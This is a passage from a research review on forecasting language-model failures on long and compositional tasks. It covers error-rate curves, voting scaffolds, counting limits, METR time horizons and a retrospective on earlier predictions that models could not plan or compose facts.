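The successful predictions described so far all used earlier results from the same models. Vasileva fitted the curve for individual instructions to results for one to eight instructions, then predicted the averages for nine to 12 with a mean error of 0.2 percentage points. Hou and colleagues used a model's results from one way of doing a task to predict its results from another. Neither test shows how well a curve would predict results for a model that nobody has run.

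The parameters vary too much across models and tasks for an average curve to be a safe guess. In Vasileva's study, each additional instruction multiplied the success rate per instruction by 0.98 for Claude 4.7 Opus and by 0.72 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If these factors stayed constant, Claude 4.7 Opus would keep 77% of its initial rate at 12 instructions and DeepSeek V4 Pro only 3%. Part of the difference may be due to formatting, because DeepSeek V4 Pro often left out the tags meant to mark its answer. Hou and colleagues also had to fit a and b separately for each combination of model and task.

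The shape of the curve may carry over from older models to new ones better than its scale does. Ord reports that k stayed around 0.6 as agents improved, and that nearly all the progress came from the parameter that lowers the risk at every length. If that continues, a forecaster could measure a new model's 50% horizon and take the curve's shape from older models. But the fits for individual models are noisy. Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon and only average results at 80%, so Ord expected an unusually low k, but the fitted value was ordinary. The value of k may also depend on METR's mix of tasks, in which case it would not apply to other sets of tasks.

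### A million steps without an error

The scaffold can affect how accuracy falls with length even more than the model does. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training for reasoning, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, the accuracy of much stronger models had collapsed at about 255 moves when they had to write the whole solution in one answer.

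Their system used separate model calls for each move. Each prompt contained a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. The prompts left out the earlier history, so they did not grow and old mistakes could not influence new answers.

The system also took a vote on every move. It kept asking for answers until one was ahead of every other by three votes. If each answer is right with probability p and all errors agree on the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, a lead of k votes gives the right result with probability

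1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a model that answers once per move has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ of completing the puzzle. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises this to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Voting only helps if each answer is more likely to be right than wrong and the errors are sufficiently independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times.

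Some moves were still unusually difficult, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since these were often signs of confused reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding the long and misformatted answers also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

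Repeated attempts are not always this independent. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each set of instructions and counted the set as solved if any attempt succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, the largest gains in success would have been 51 to 54 percentage points, but they were 22 to 24. Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote on the final total helped only marginally.

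Meyerson's method needs at least three answers per move, or more than three million in total. The required lead in votes grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total computation grows in proportion to s ln s. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of moves assigned to each call, because error-free answers become rare. At one error in 1,000 moves, assigning 10,000 moves to each call would require about 22,000 attempts for each usable vote.

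The run shows that compositional depth alone does not limit what a system of model calls can do. The chosen method has more than a million dependent steps, but a position of 20 disks takes only about 32 bits to describe, and the system passed on the exact position after every move. The error rate per move also stayed nearly the same as the researchers added disks, so they could estimate it from a sample of moves, choose the model and voting rule, and predict the cost before attempting the full puzzle.

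This worked because Meyerson and colleagues already knew a correct strategy and how to divide it into small steps. For most tasks, neither is given. They also tried having models divide up the task themselves, but report only promising preliminary results on multiplying large numbers.

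## Measurements across many models and benchmarks

A curve fitted to one model's results is poor at predicting how an untested model will perform. Researchers who measure many models can look for methods that generalize, such as a quick test whose result predicts performance on other tasks, or a way of rating tasks that works for every model.

A predictor based on a task's formal structure has to beat a simpler one based on the model's general capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. A forecaster can expect a new model to do about as well on a task as models with similar scores did, without analysing the task.

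But one number per model cannot show which of two untried tasks is harder. A high number also doesn't mean a model is good enough for a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest index.

### Counting identical items

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count the identical letters in a comma-separated list, one of the simplest tasks that depend on the whole input. They tested each length once, from one item up to at most 3,000. They defined a model's *counting capacity* as the cutoff length that best separates the lengths at which it is usually right from those at which it is usually wrong.

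Running many of the models both with and without reasoning gave 296 measurements. Wherever a limit could be located, the model lost count abruptly. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% while the row of items grew by only a tenth of the model's counting capacity. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Across release years, the median limit rose 1.6-fold, while the amount of text that models can take in grew about 80-fold.

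None of the structural measures would have predicted a limit of 50. Storing a running count up to 50 takes fewer than six bits, less than storing the order of five objects, and merging partial counts in pairs takes six rounds. The limit also changes with the letter and the separator, while these measures stay the same. One leading model counted to 89 with commas between the letters but only to 19 with section signs.

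The ranking of models was more consistent across versions of the task than their counting limits were. Across 16 models and 11 versions, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in counting capacity (on a logarithmic scale) and differences between versions for 6%. Among six open models with similar capacities, the shares were 39% and 30%. A forecaster who has measured a model's limit on one version therefore can't assume the same limit on another.

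Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash often gave answers that were exactly 100 too low. It made the same error when it had to write the number in words or as separate digits, so the error did not come from writing out the final answer.

### When written notes help

In 77 models that can run with reasoning on or off, the median change in counting capacity from turning reasoning on was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many output tokens. Sixteen of these models had run out of tokens while reasoning. Quadrupling their token limit raised the median change from zero to one item.

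Reasoning helped models track swaps much more than it helped them count. Dai and Fan asked models to track four objects through a series of swaps, a task similar to the five-object one in the proofs about single passes. With reasoning on, 12 of 13 models could follow longer series, and the median improvement was 4.6-fold. In the same comparison, counting capacity rose by a factor of only 1.07.

According to Dai and Fan, written notes help only when the model can name the state and find its place again. After the twelfth swap, a model can write where each object is, then find the thirteenth swap in the prompt and continue. In a row of identical letters, writing "50 so far" does not help the model find the fifty-first letter, because it looks the same as the others. Three models also followed chains of pointers and did other tasks with a nameable state at sizes several times their counting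 capacities.

A model could try to get around this by copying out the row with a number beside each letter. But two models asked only to copy the row both began to make mistakes after a few hundred items, so this method would also fail on long rows. The explanation also describes only the average. In tests on open models, reasoning raised the limit by 64% in one model and 113% in another, and lowered it by 40% in a third, which counted in groups and ran out of tokens.

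No theorem rules out counting at these lengths, and Dai and Fan say that none predicts it either. They switched off tools, so the limit applies to models working from text alone.

The researchers examined how six open models represent the count internally. Beyond the limit, the early layers still carried a weakened signal of the count, but by the last layer the signal fell as the true count rose. In three of the models, the researchers replaced the internal states of one row's last eight to twelve letters with states from another row. The model then often continued from the other row's count.

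The same replacement also changed one model's answers about swapped objects. The positions the model reported matched the other history in 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% after a dummy replacement. This suggests that models may carry counts and object positions in similar ways, but the evidence comes from a single model.

### Counting capacity and longer tasks

If a counting test measured an ability that long tasks need, it could be a cheap substitute for expensive tests. Dai and Fan screened 66 benchmarks for a connection to counting using partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third explains. The third quantity was the Epoch index.

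METR's time horizon had a partial correlation of 0.74 with counting capacity across 24 models. Two other benchmarks were similarly correlated with counting before adjustment, but their partial correlations were only 0.07 and 0.30. Searching many benchmarks can turn up strong correlations by chance, but after a standard correction for all 66 comparisons, the probability of such a result by chance was still below 0.4%.

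A real correlation may still add little to a forecast. To test this, the researchers predicted the horizons of each developer's models from those of the other developers. The Epoch index alone explained 81% of the variation, and adding counting capacity raised this to 90%. But when they repeatedly resampled the models, the estimated gain was six percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 30. With so few models, a forecaster can't tell whether adding counting capacity improves a forecast based on general capability.

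The connection between counting and object tracking is also uncertain. Without reasoning, models that counted further could usually track more swaps, with a correlation of 0.66 across 22 models. Leaving out the five Anthropic models lowered the correlation to 0.31, so much of the connection may reflect differences between developers.

Dai and Fan say they have not shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks. They also find it unclear why an ability that reasoning does not improve should matter to agents that constantly write notes. Perhaps an agent must reread and combine its notes in one pass before each step, so this ability would limit how many notes it can use. They suggest testing this idea by varying the length of an agent's notes.

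### The time skilled people need

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, times their attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task, usually six times, and a program scores the result. METR leaves out tasks that people could easily split into independent parts, so it would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Human time therefore depends partly on compositional depth, but also on how much a person has to learn, search for and type.

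METR then fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls. METR (2026) derives the horizon for any other success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of it.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's report on leading public models in early 2026 gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. These figures imply a β of two thirds, which would put the 99% horizon at 44 seconds. That last estimate depends heavily on the assumed curve, as the comparison with constant-risk curves showed.

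Horizons have since become too long for the original tasks to measure well, and in May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days) for models since 2023.

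The time a task takes people may be a less useful predictor of AI failure when the work depends on judgment. For its update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

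### How well human time predicts success

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each test taker an ability and each question a difficulty. For model j and task i, the logarithm of the odds of success is

αⱼ − βθᵢ,

where αⱼ is the model's ability, θᵢ is the task's difficulty for AI, and β sets how strongly difficulty affects success. Each task's difficulty depends partly on how long people take, through a flexible curve that is the same for all models. The rest comes from the family of similar tasks it belongs to and from the task itself.

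Overall, tasks that took people longer were harder for AI, but difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When the researchers tested their method on families of tasks they had left out when fitting it, its average score was better than that of METR's type of curve on all 12 measures.

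Repeated runs also show that success depends on something important besides human time. If it depended only on human time and chance, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. GPT-5's split between tasks it always solved and tasks of similar length it never solved is therefore part of a wider pattern.

The human times are uncertain. METR lacked a valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. In other fields, human time may not be useful for predicting AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the two were only weakly related on video-understanding tasks, and a later study with a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant work.

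They also compared horizons with general ability on METR's tasks. The models' ability scores, once rescaled, were almost identical to METR's published horizons, so the horizon adds little to an ordinary ability score for comparing models. Human time is more useful for a new task, because a forecaster can estimate it before any model attempts the task, while a general capability score doesn't indicate how difficult the task is.

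### Rating what a task demands

A task can be hard for one model because it needs specialist knowledge and hard for another because it needs long reasoning. A single difficulty score cannot represent both demands, so Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate tasks on 18 scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their system is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels".

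Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it contains. For example, ten simple additions need no more mathematical ability than one, but they offer more chances to make a mistake. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess.

A language model rates each question, following written instructions that describe each level from 0 to 5 or above and give three examples of it. In one question, a girl leaves a marble in a basket, and another girl moves it while the first is away. Predicting where the first girl will look might be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

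To apply the system to a model, they run the model on these questions. For each scale, they plot the model's success against the demand and use the curve to estimate its ability. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question's demand on the second scale (4) exceeds the model's ability (2), even though the model is strong on the third.

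Zhou and colleagues train a separate program, called an assessor, on each model's past results to make more accurate predictions. The assessor takes a question's demand levels and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. In tests with 15 models, this approach outperformed predictors based on numerical summaries of the question's text and predictors made by fine-tuning a language model. The advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks the assessor had not been trained on.

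ADeLe can therefore make predictions about new tasks, but only for models that have already answered its questions. A smaller selection of the questions gives consistent results, so a new model doesn't need to answer them all. To forecast how a model that doesn't exist yet will perform, a forecaster would also have to predict its abilities.

The baselines in that comparison did not include a general capability score. Some of the other results suggest that a single score would lose useful information. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason at length improved their logical and quantitative abilities. Two models with the same overall score could therefore fail on different questions. No one has yet measured how much the 18 scales improve predictions over using one ability score per model and one difficulty score per question.

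The ratings depend only on the task, so they are structural measures in a broad sense. But they come in whole levels, which are too coarse to locate sudden failures like the one in counting, where adding 10% more items can make a model fail. The instructions also describe demands in terms that people understand, so the ratings may miss difficulties specific to models. For example, separators that make counting harder for a model may not make it harder for a person.

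### Concepts that interfere inside a model

Some failures depend on how a particular model stores information. *Lossy Superposition*, an abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, predicts which combinations of ideas a model will get wrong. The full paper is *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

A model represents each concept as a direction in a space with fewer dimensions than there are concepts, so some directions must lie close together. This arrangement is called superposition. In theory, a model can still recover each concept exactly if only a few are active at once, but noise makes concepts with close directions harder to separate. Lu and colleagues expected models to fail more often on combinations of such concepts.

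For two concepts with directions a and b, their measure of interference is half the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them:

½ |cos(a, b)|.

It is zero when the directions are at right angles and 0.25 when the angle is 60 degrees. For larger combinations, each direction's similarities to all the others are added up and divided by the number of directions, and the highest result is used.

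One test used two-step questions, such as "In what year was the author of *1984* born?" The researchers measured the model's internal state on each step separately, without giving it the combined question. They included only questions for which the model could answer both steps. They then grouped the combined questions by interference. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, the correlation between a group's interference and its accuracy was −0.855. Two larger open models gave similar results.

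In another test, the researchers predicted whether a model could give a fact in another language by comparing the fact's direction in English with the main directions of that language. For Llama-3.2-3B, the predictions in every language beat a guess based on the model's overall failure rate. For Qwen2.5-14B, they did not beat that guess in Chinese, possibly because the model had learned the facts directly in Chinese.

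The measure depends on the model as well as the task because each model learns its own directions. Lu and colleagues trained small models on simple commands from the same set, such as "jump twice", but varied how many different commands the training data included. Models trained on 8% of the commands arranged the concepts differently from models trained on 80%. A measure based only on the task's structure would be the same for both, even though the interference differs.

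Outsiders also cannot make the forecast for a model whose developer keeps it private, because they cannot measure its internal states. Even with access, Lu and colleagues needed to test some combinations, because they used results on 10% of the examples to decide which layer to measure. Their method then ranks the remaining combinations by risk, but it doesn't give a probability of failure for each one.

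### Tasks that are easy for people

In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They built it from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly in a single try. These five models' average fell to 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

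The 73% depends on which questions the researchers chose, so it isn't the share of all model failures that come from vision. Other tests point to the same weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that models had consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. In *StateSight* (2026), which tests whether models can work out spatial arrangements from pictures, the most common mistake was misperceiving or wrongly reconstructing the image.

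On the spatial questions about real images in *FlowBench* (2026), however, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category. On questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, it was right 85.6% of the time and people were right 71.3%. The people and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is approximate. On simulated scenes, people did better than every model that hadn't been specially trained.

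The structural measures probably would not have identified the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam* as hard for models. A short answer has low output entropy, and a question about one detail of a picture may need little memory and few dependent steps. Circuit complexity is hard to apply because nobody has an exact definition of which arrangements of pixels count as a cup in front of a box. Much of human visual processing takes no conscious effort, so these questions may require a lot of computation even though people answer them easily.

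ADeLe would not have flagged them with its current questions, because all 16,108 are text, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). The bandwidth model might separate questions about one detail of an image from those that require combining many parts, but it assumes that the AI model has received the relevant information correctly.

A measure of how much information the model loses when it encodes its input would be more relevant. Vision models usually convert an image into a limited number of tokens before they answer, and this may discard a small detail. Later reasoning could not recover that detail, just as a model with a fixed memory cannot copy a string too long to fit in it. To predict such a failure, a forecaster would need to know how much detail the question requires and how much the model's image processing preserves.

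## How earlier predictions of failure held up on later models

Researchers have often predicted that some feature of a task would keep language models from doing it. Newer models make it possible to check these predictions. Many of the predictions covered only one kind of model in one setup, but readers often applied them more broadly.

### How the cases were chosen

In each case below, researchers published a prediction of failure on a known date and gave a structural reason for it, such as composition or the length of a plan. Someone later tested newer models on the same task or a similar one.

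The sample is biased because all the claims are well known. Well-known claims are more likely to be retested, and developers may train their models on well-known tests. Some of the limits still hold, but the share of these predictions that did not hold up can't be used to estimate the share among all such predictions.

A fairer sample would consist of claims picked at random from a catalog before anyone looked up their outcomes. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) could serve as the catalog. It labels some failures "fundamental", meaning that they usually come from the architecture and affect many different tasks.

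### Composition and long arithmetic

In January 2025 Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* reported results "suggesting a hard limit" on compositional tasks. It drew on the proofs by Peng, Chen and their colleagues and on tests that Dziri and colleagues ran on GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4's accuracy at multiplication fell from 59% with three-digit numbers to 4% with four-digit ones. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, it solved all of those with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four of each, and none with five of each.

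The theorems still hold, and no later model can refute them. Peng accurately described their scope in the article, saying that a larger model can solve harder problems but will still fail on even harder ones. The article also mentioned written reasoning, the main way around the theorems, but dismissed it as more sophisticated pattern matching. Later results can't confirm or refute that judgment because it doesn't predict failure on any specific task.

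Later models did much better than GPT-4 on long arithmetic. *Will any language model trained without large number arithmetic* was a market on the prediction site Manifold about whether a model would generalize from short numbers to much longer ones by 2026. Its creator settled it as "yes" in January 2026, after testing Claude Opus on 100-digit arithmetic. This is weak evidence about multiplication in a single pass, since the rules allowed written reasoning and accepted addition alone. Outsiders also do not know how long the numbers in Claude's training data were.

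The Quanta article also described a cleaner test. Researchers trained a transformer to add numbers of up to 20 digits, with extra information about position attached to each digit. The model then added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% for a model without the extra information. Changing how the model represented its input removed most of a failure that had looked like a limit on length.

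### A very long proof with a checker

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach, and Anthropic's model Claude did much of the work. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

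A forecaster who extrapolated from GPT-4's performance on multiplication would not have expected a language model to produce a correct argument this long. Much of the difference comes from the proof checker, Lean. If a model made one error per million lines and nothing caught the errors, the chance that 17 million lines contained no errors would be e⁻¹⁷, or about 4 in 100 million. When Lean catches an error, the model only has to try that step again. In the formula that Dziri and colleagues derived for long calculations, a checker raises c, the chance of recovering from an error.

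The number of lines in the proof overstates its compositional depth, because many lines do not depend on one another. A version from five days later has only 76,000 lines. The example also gives no evidence about tasks that lack a checker, which include most work outside mathematics and programming.

### Two facts and no written steps

A two-hop question requires a model to find one fact and use it to look up another. *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, November 2024) reported that models fail to combine facts they have learned separately unless they write out the intermediate answer. The researchers trained several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional entities. The training data included two-hop questions about some of these entities, to teach the general method, and the researchers tested the models on the others. The models answered single-hop questions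 accurately and did well on two-hop questions with a chain of thought, but did no better than chance on two-hop questions without one.

The original subtitle stated the failure as a general fact about language models. A later version has the more cautious title *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024).

Models can sometimes combine facts they learned in their original training. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* left out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data. The best models could combine the facts in 80% of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year. Compositional depth cannot explain the difference, because it is two in both cases.

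Newer models can follow longer chains. In September 2026 Subramani gave 24 prompts requiring an immediate answer to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and confirmed that neither model had used any reasoning tokens. Four of the prompts ended with the same steps, but each started further back than the last. To answer the shortest, a model had to identify the inventor a capital's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number.

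| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy fell as the chain grew, consistent with a forecast based on depth. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are rare, compared with two to three for Sol. This was an informal test with 20 to 50 attempts per prompt, so the difference between 70% and 62% may be due to chance.

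Neither model depth nor past trends would have predicted the improvement. Astra's opaque serial depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Subramani suspects its looped design helps by giving the model several chances to look up a fact. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covered 43 benchmarks, found that the 50% time horizon without written reasoning had doubled roughly every year since 2019, reaching about three minutes with GPT-5.5. Early estimates for Astra were about 30 minutes, a tenfold increase that would have taken more than three years at the old rate. The time a task takes people did not predict Astra's failures well either. Subramani thinks the questions Astra missed would take people who know the facts less than two minutes.

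Models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler tokens, which are meaningless text placed before the answer. But *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* found that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%.

### Why newly taught facts still resist combination

The original finding has held up best for facts that developers add to a finished model. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) changed facts in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After learning that a person is now a citizen of Japan, for example, a model could name the new country but usually not the head of state of "the country she is a citizen of". The models recalled at least 97% of the new facts but answered only about 30% of two-hop questions like this one. With their original knowledge, they had answered 51% to 54% of the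 corresponding questions.

Shi traced the failure to where the model stores the new fact. The second lookup reads the intermediate answer, here the country, from the model's middle layers. Ordinary fine-tuning mainly changes the model's output and leaves the old country in those layers. When Shi replaced the internal state there with the state produced by reading the word "Japan", accuracy rose from 21–28% to about 55% in one of the models. Training the models directly to produce this state raised accuracy to 62–71% across the three models.

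The limit therefore persists under ordinary fine-tuning, but it is not built into the architecture. But Shi's models already knew the second fact, so the result leaves open the harder case where both facts are new.

In a related result, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models combined facts reliably when the second step resembled those in the training data and always failed when it did not. The models' lower layers computed the intermediate answer, but their upper layers had learned to turn it into an output instead of using it for another lookup. Training that let the models reuse the same internal circuitry for both steps substantially improved the results.

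### Planning with blocks

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) tested models on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and on a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which changes the names of actions and relations but keeps the logic. Among models without training in reasoning, the best solved 62.6% of the plain problems, and none solved 5% of the disguised ones. Every structural measure is the same for both versions, so none could have predicted this gap.

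Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that models could not plan robustly by "approximate retrieval alone", but left open what reasoning models might do. OpenAI's o1-preview, then a week old, solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only 23.6% of plain problems that needed at least 20 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues noted that the preview seemed to have a cap on reasoning tokens, which may have lowered its scores. Their follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), found a similar gap on delivery problems, with 94% solved in the plain version and 52% in a disguised one.

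*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) then tested models on 360 new, much harder tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan.

| Solver | Plain tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
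| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a specialised planning program | 234 | 234 |

Several of the models' valid plans were more than 200 steps long. In four of the domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the disguised puzzle, which may have helped it there. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when they were disguised, so recognition does not explain most of its success.

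The broad claim that language models cannot plan has therefore failed, but the narrower claim about models without training in reasoning still fits GPT-4.1. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes the same change in the wider debate. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they say specialised programs still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

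Results also depend on whether a model works alone or with planning software. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) used four sets of planning problems, including Mystery Blocksworld. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% on its own. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but it solved every problem in three of the four sets when a scaffold connected it to planning software.

### Grid puzzles that combine rules

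*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) is a set of colored-grid puzzles designed to require compositional reasoning. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Some puzzles combine several interacting rules, and others have steps that depend on the result of the previous step. At least two people had solved each puzzle, and people took 2.7 minutes on average. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and Chollet and colleagues treated scores below 5% as noise.

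Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, wrote at its launch in March 2025 that the missing abilities do not emerge from "scaling up" alone (quoted in Willison 2025). In December 2025, ARC Prize reported a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. By November 2026, it had reported 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). These scores do not refute Kamradt's claim, because the newer models also differed from earlier ones in training and in how they used written reasoning.

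In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) reported that every type of system scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and inferred "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization". Their own figures included an exception to this pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a factor of 1.35.

Vahdati and colleagues suspected that computing power was hiding the limit in expensive models, and pointed out that the best entry in a competition with a tight computing budget had scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the competition's best entry scored 91.25% a year after that result.

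### Four kinds of outcome

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| The theorem still holds | Without written reasoning, a transformer of fixed size fails at composition once the problem is large enough |
| The theorem holds, but models get around it | Long arithmetic with written reasoning; a very long proof with a checker |
| The extrapolation failed | Language models cannot plan; low ARC-AGI-2 scores reveal a fundamental limit; models cannot combine two facts without writing |
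| The limit persists | Combining facts after ordinary fine-tuning; finding the shortest plan |

None of the failed extrapolations followed from a theorem. People assumed each time that one generation's scores reflected a property of the task or of all language models. A forecaster should therefore give little weight to claims that a limit is "fundamental" unless a proof supports them and covers the setup in question. But improvement is not guaranteed either, and the number of identical items that models can count has risen only slowly.

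### What a proper test would need

This record can't show how accurate structural forecasts are, because people chose the cases and judged the claims afterwards. In a proper test, forecasters would register their predictions before a model's release. They would name the tasks, including some they expect the model to do well on, and define success, for example as at least 95% accuracy on 200 new problems.

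Forecasts would also have to specify the test setup, because otherwise they could be right or wrong depending on which settings the tester used. On ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark of interactive games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold improvement from similar changes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

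Each prediction should be a probability, p, that the model will succeed. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where o is 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. In this invented example, the model succeeds at tasks A, B and C and fails at D.

| Basis of the forecast | A | B | C | D | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural measure | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
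| General capability | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Human time | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| Constant guess | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The squared errors of the structural forecast are 0.01, 0.04, 0.49 and 0.01, and most of the total comes from task C, where the forecast was confidently wrong. It beats the constant guess and does about as well as the forecast based on human time, but the one based on general capability does better. A real test would need many more tasks from unrelated families, because models tend to succeed or fail on similar tasks together. The constant guess should also come from earlier results, such as the share of comparable tasks that the previous model solved, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards.

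One Manifold question, *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, comes close to this design. It was about whether, by 2026, a model would be able to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died without written steps. The model had to be a recognisable transformer with no special training on such questions, and it always had to choose its most probable token. The prompt could not include similar examples.

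The market's probability of a yes was 49% at one point and 90% in a later snapshot. The Brier scores for those forecasts are 0.26 and 0.01 if the answer is yes, or 0.24 and 0.81 if it is no. A single question can't show whether a forecasting method works. The probabilities also don't test a structural measure, because the traders could use any evidence they liked.

The studies described earlier meet only part of the standard. *Steerable but Not Decodable* registered ranges of scores instead of probabilities, Altabaa and colleagues tested models that already existed, and Zhou and colleagues needed a model's earlier results. None used a structural measure to register probabilities for an unreleased model and then compared them with predictions based on a constant guess, general capability and the time the task takes people.

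## Forecasting dangerous and safety-critical tasks

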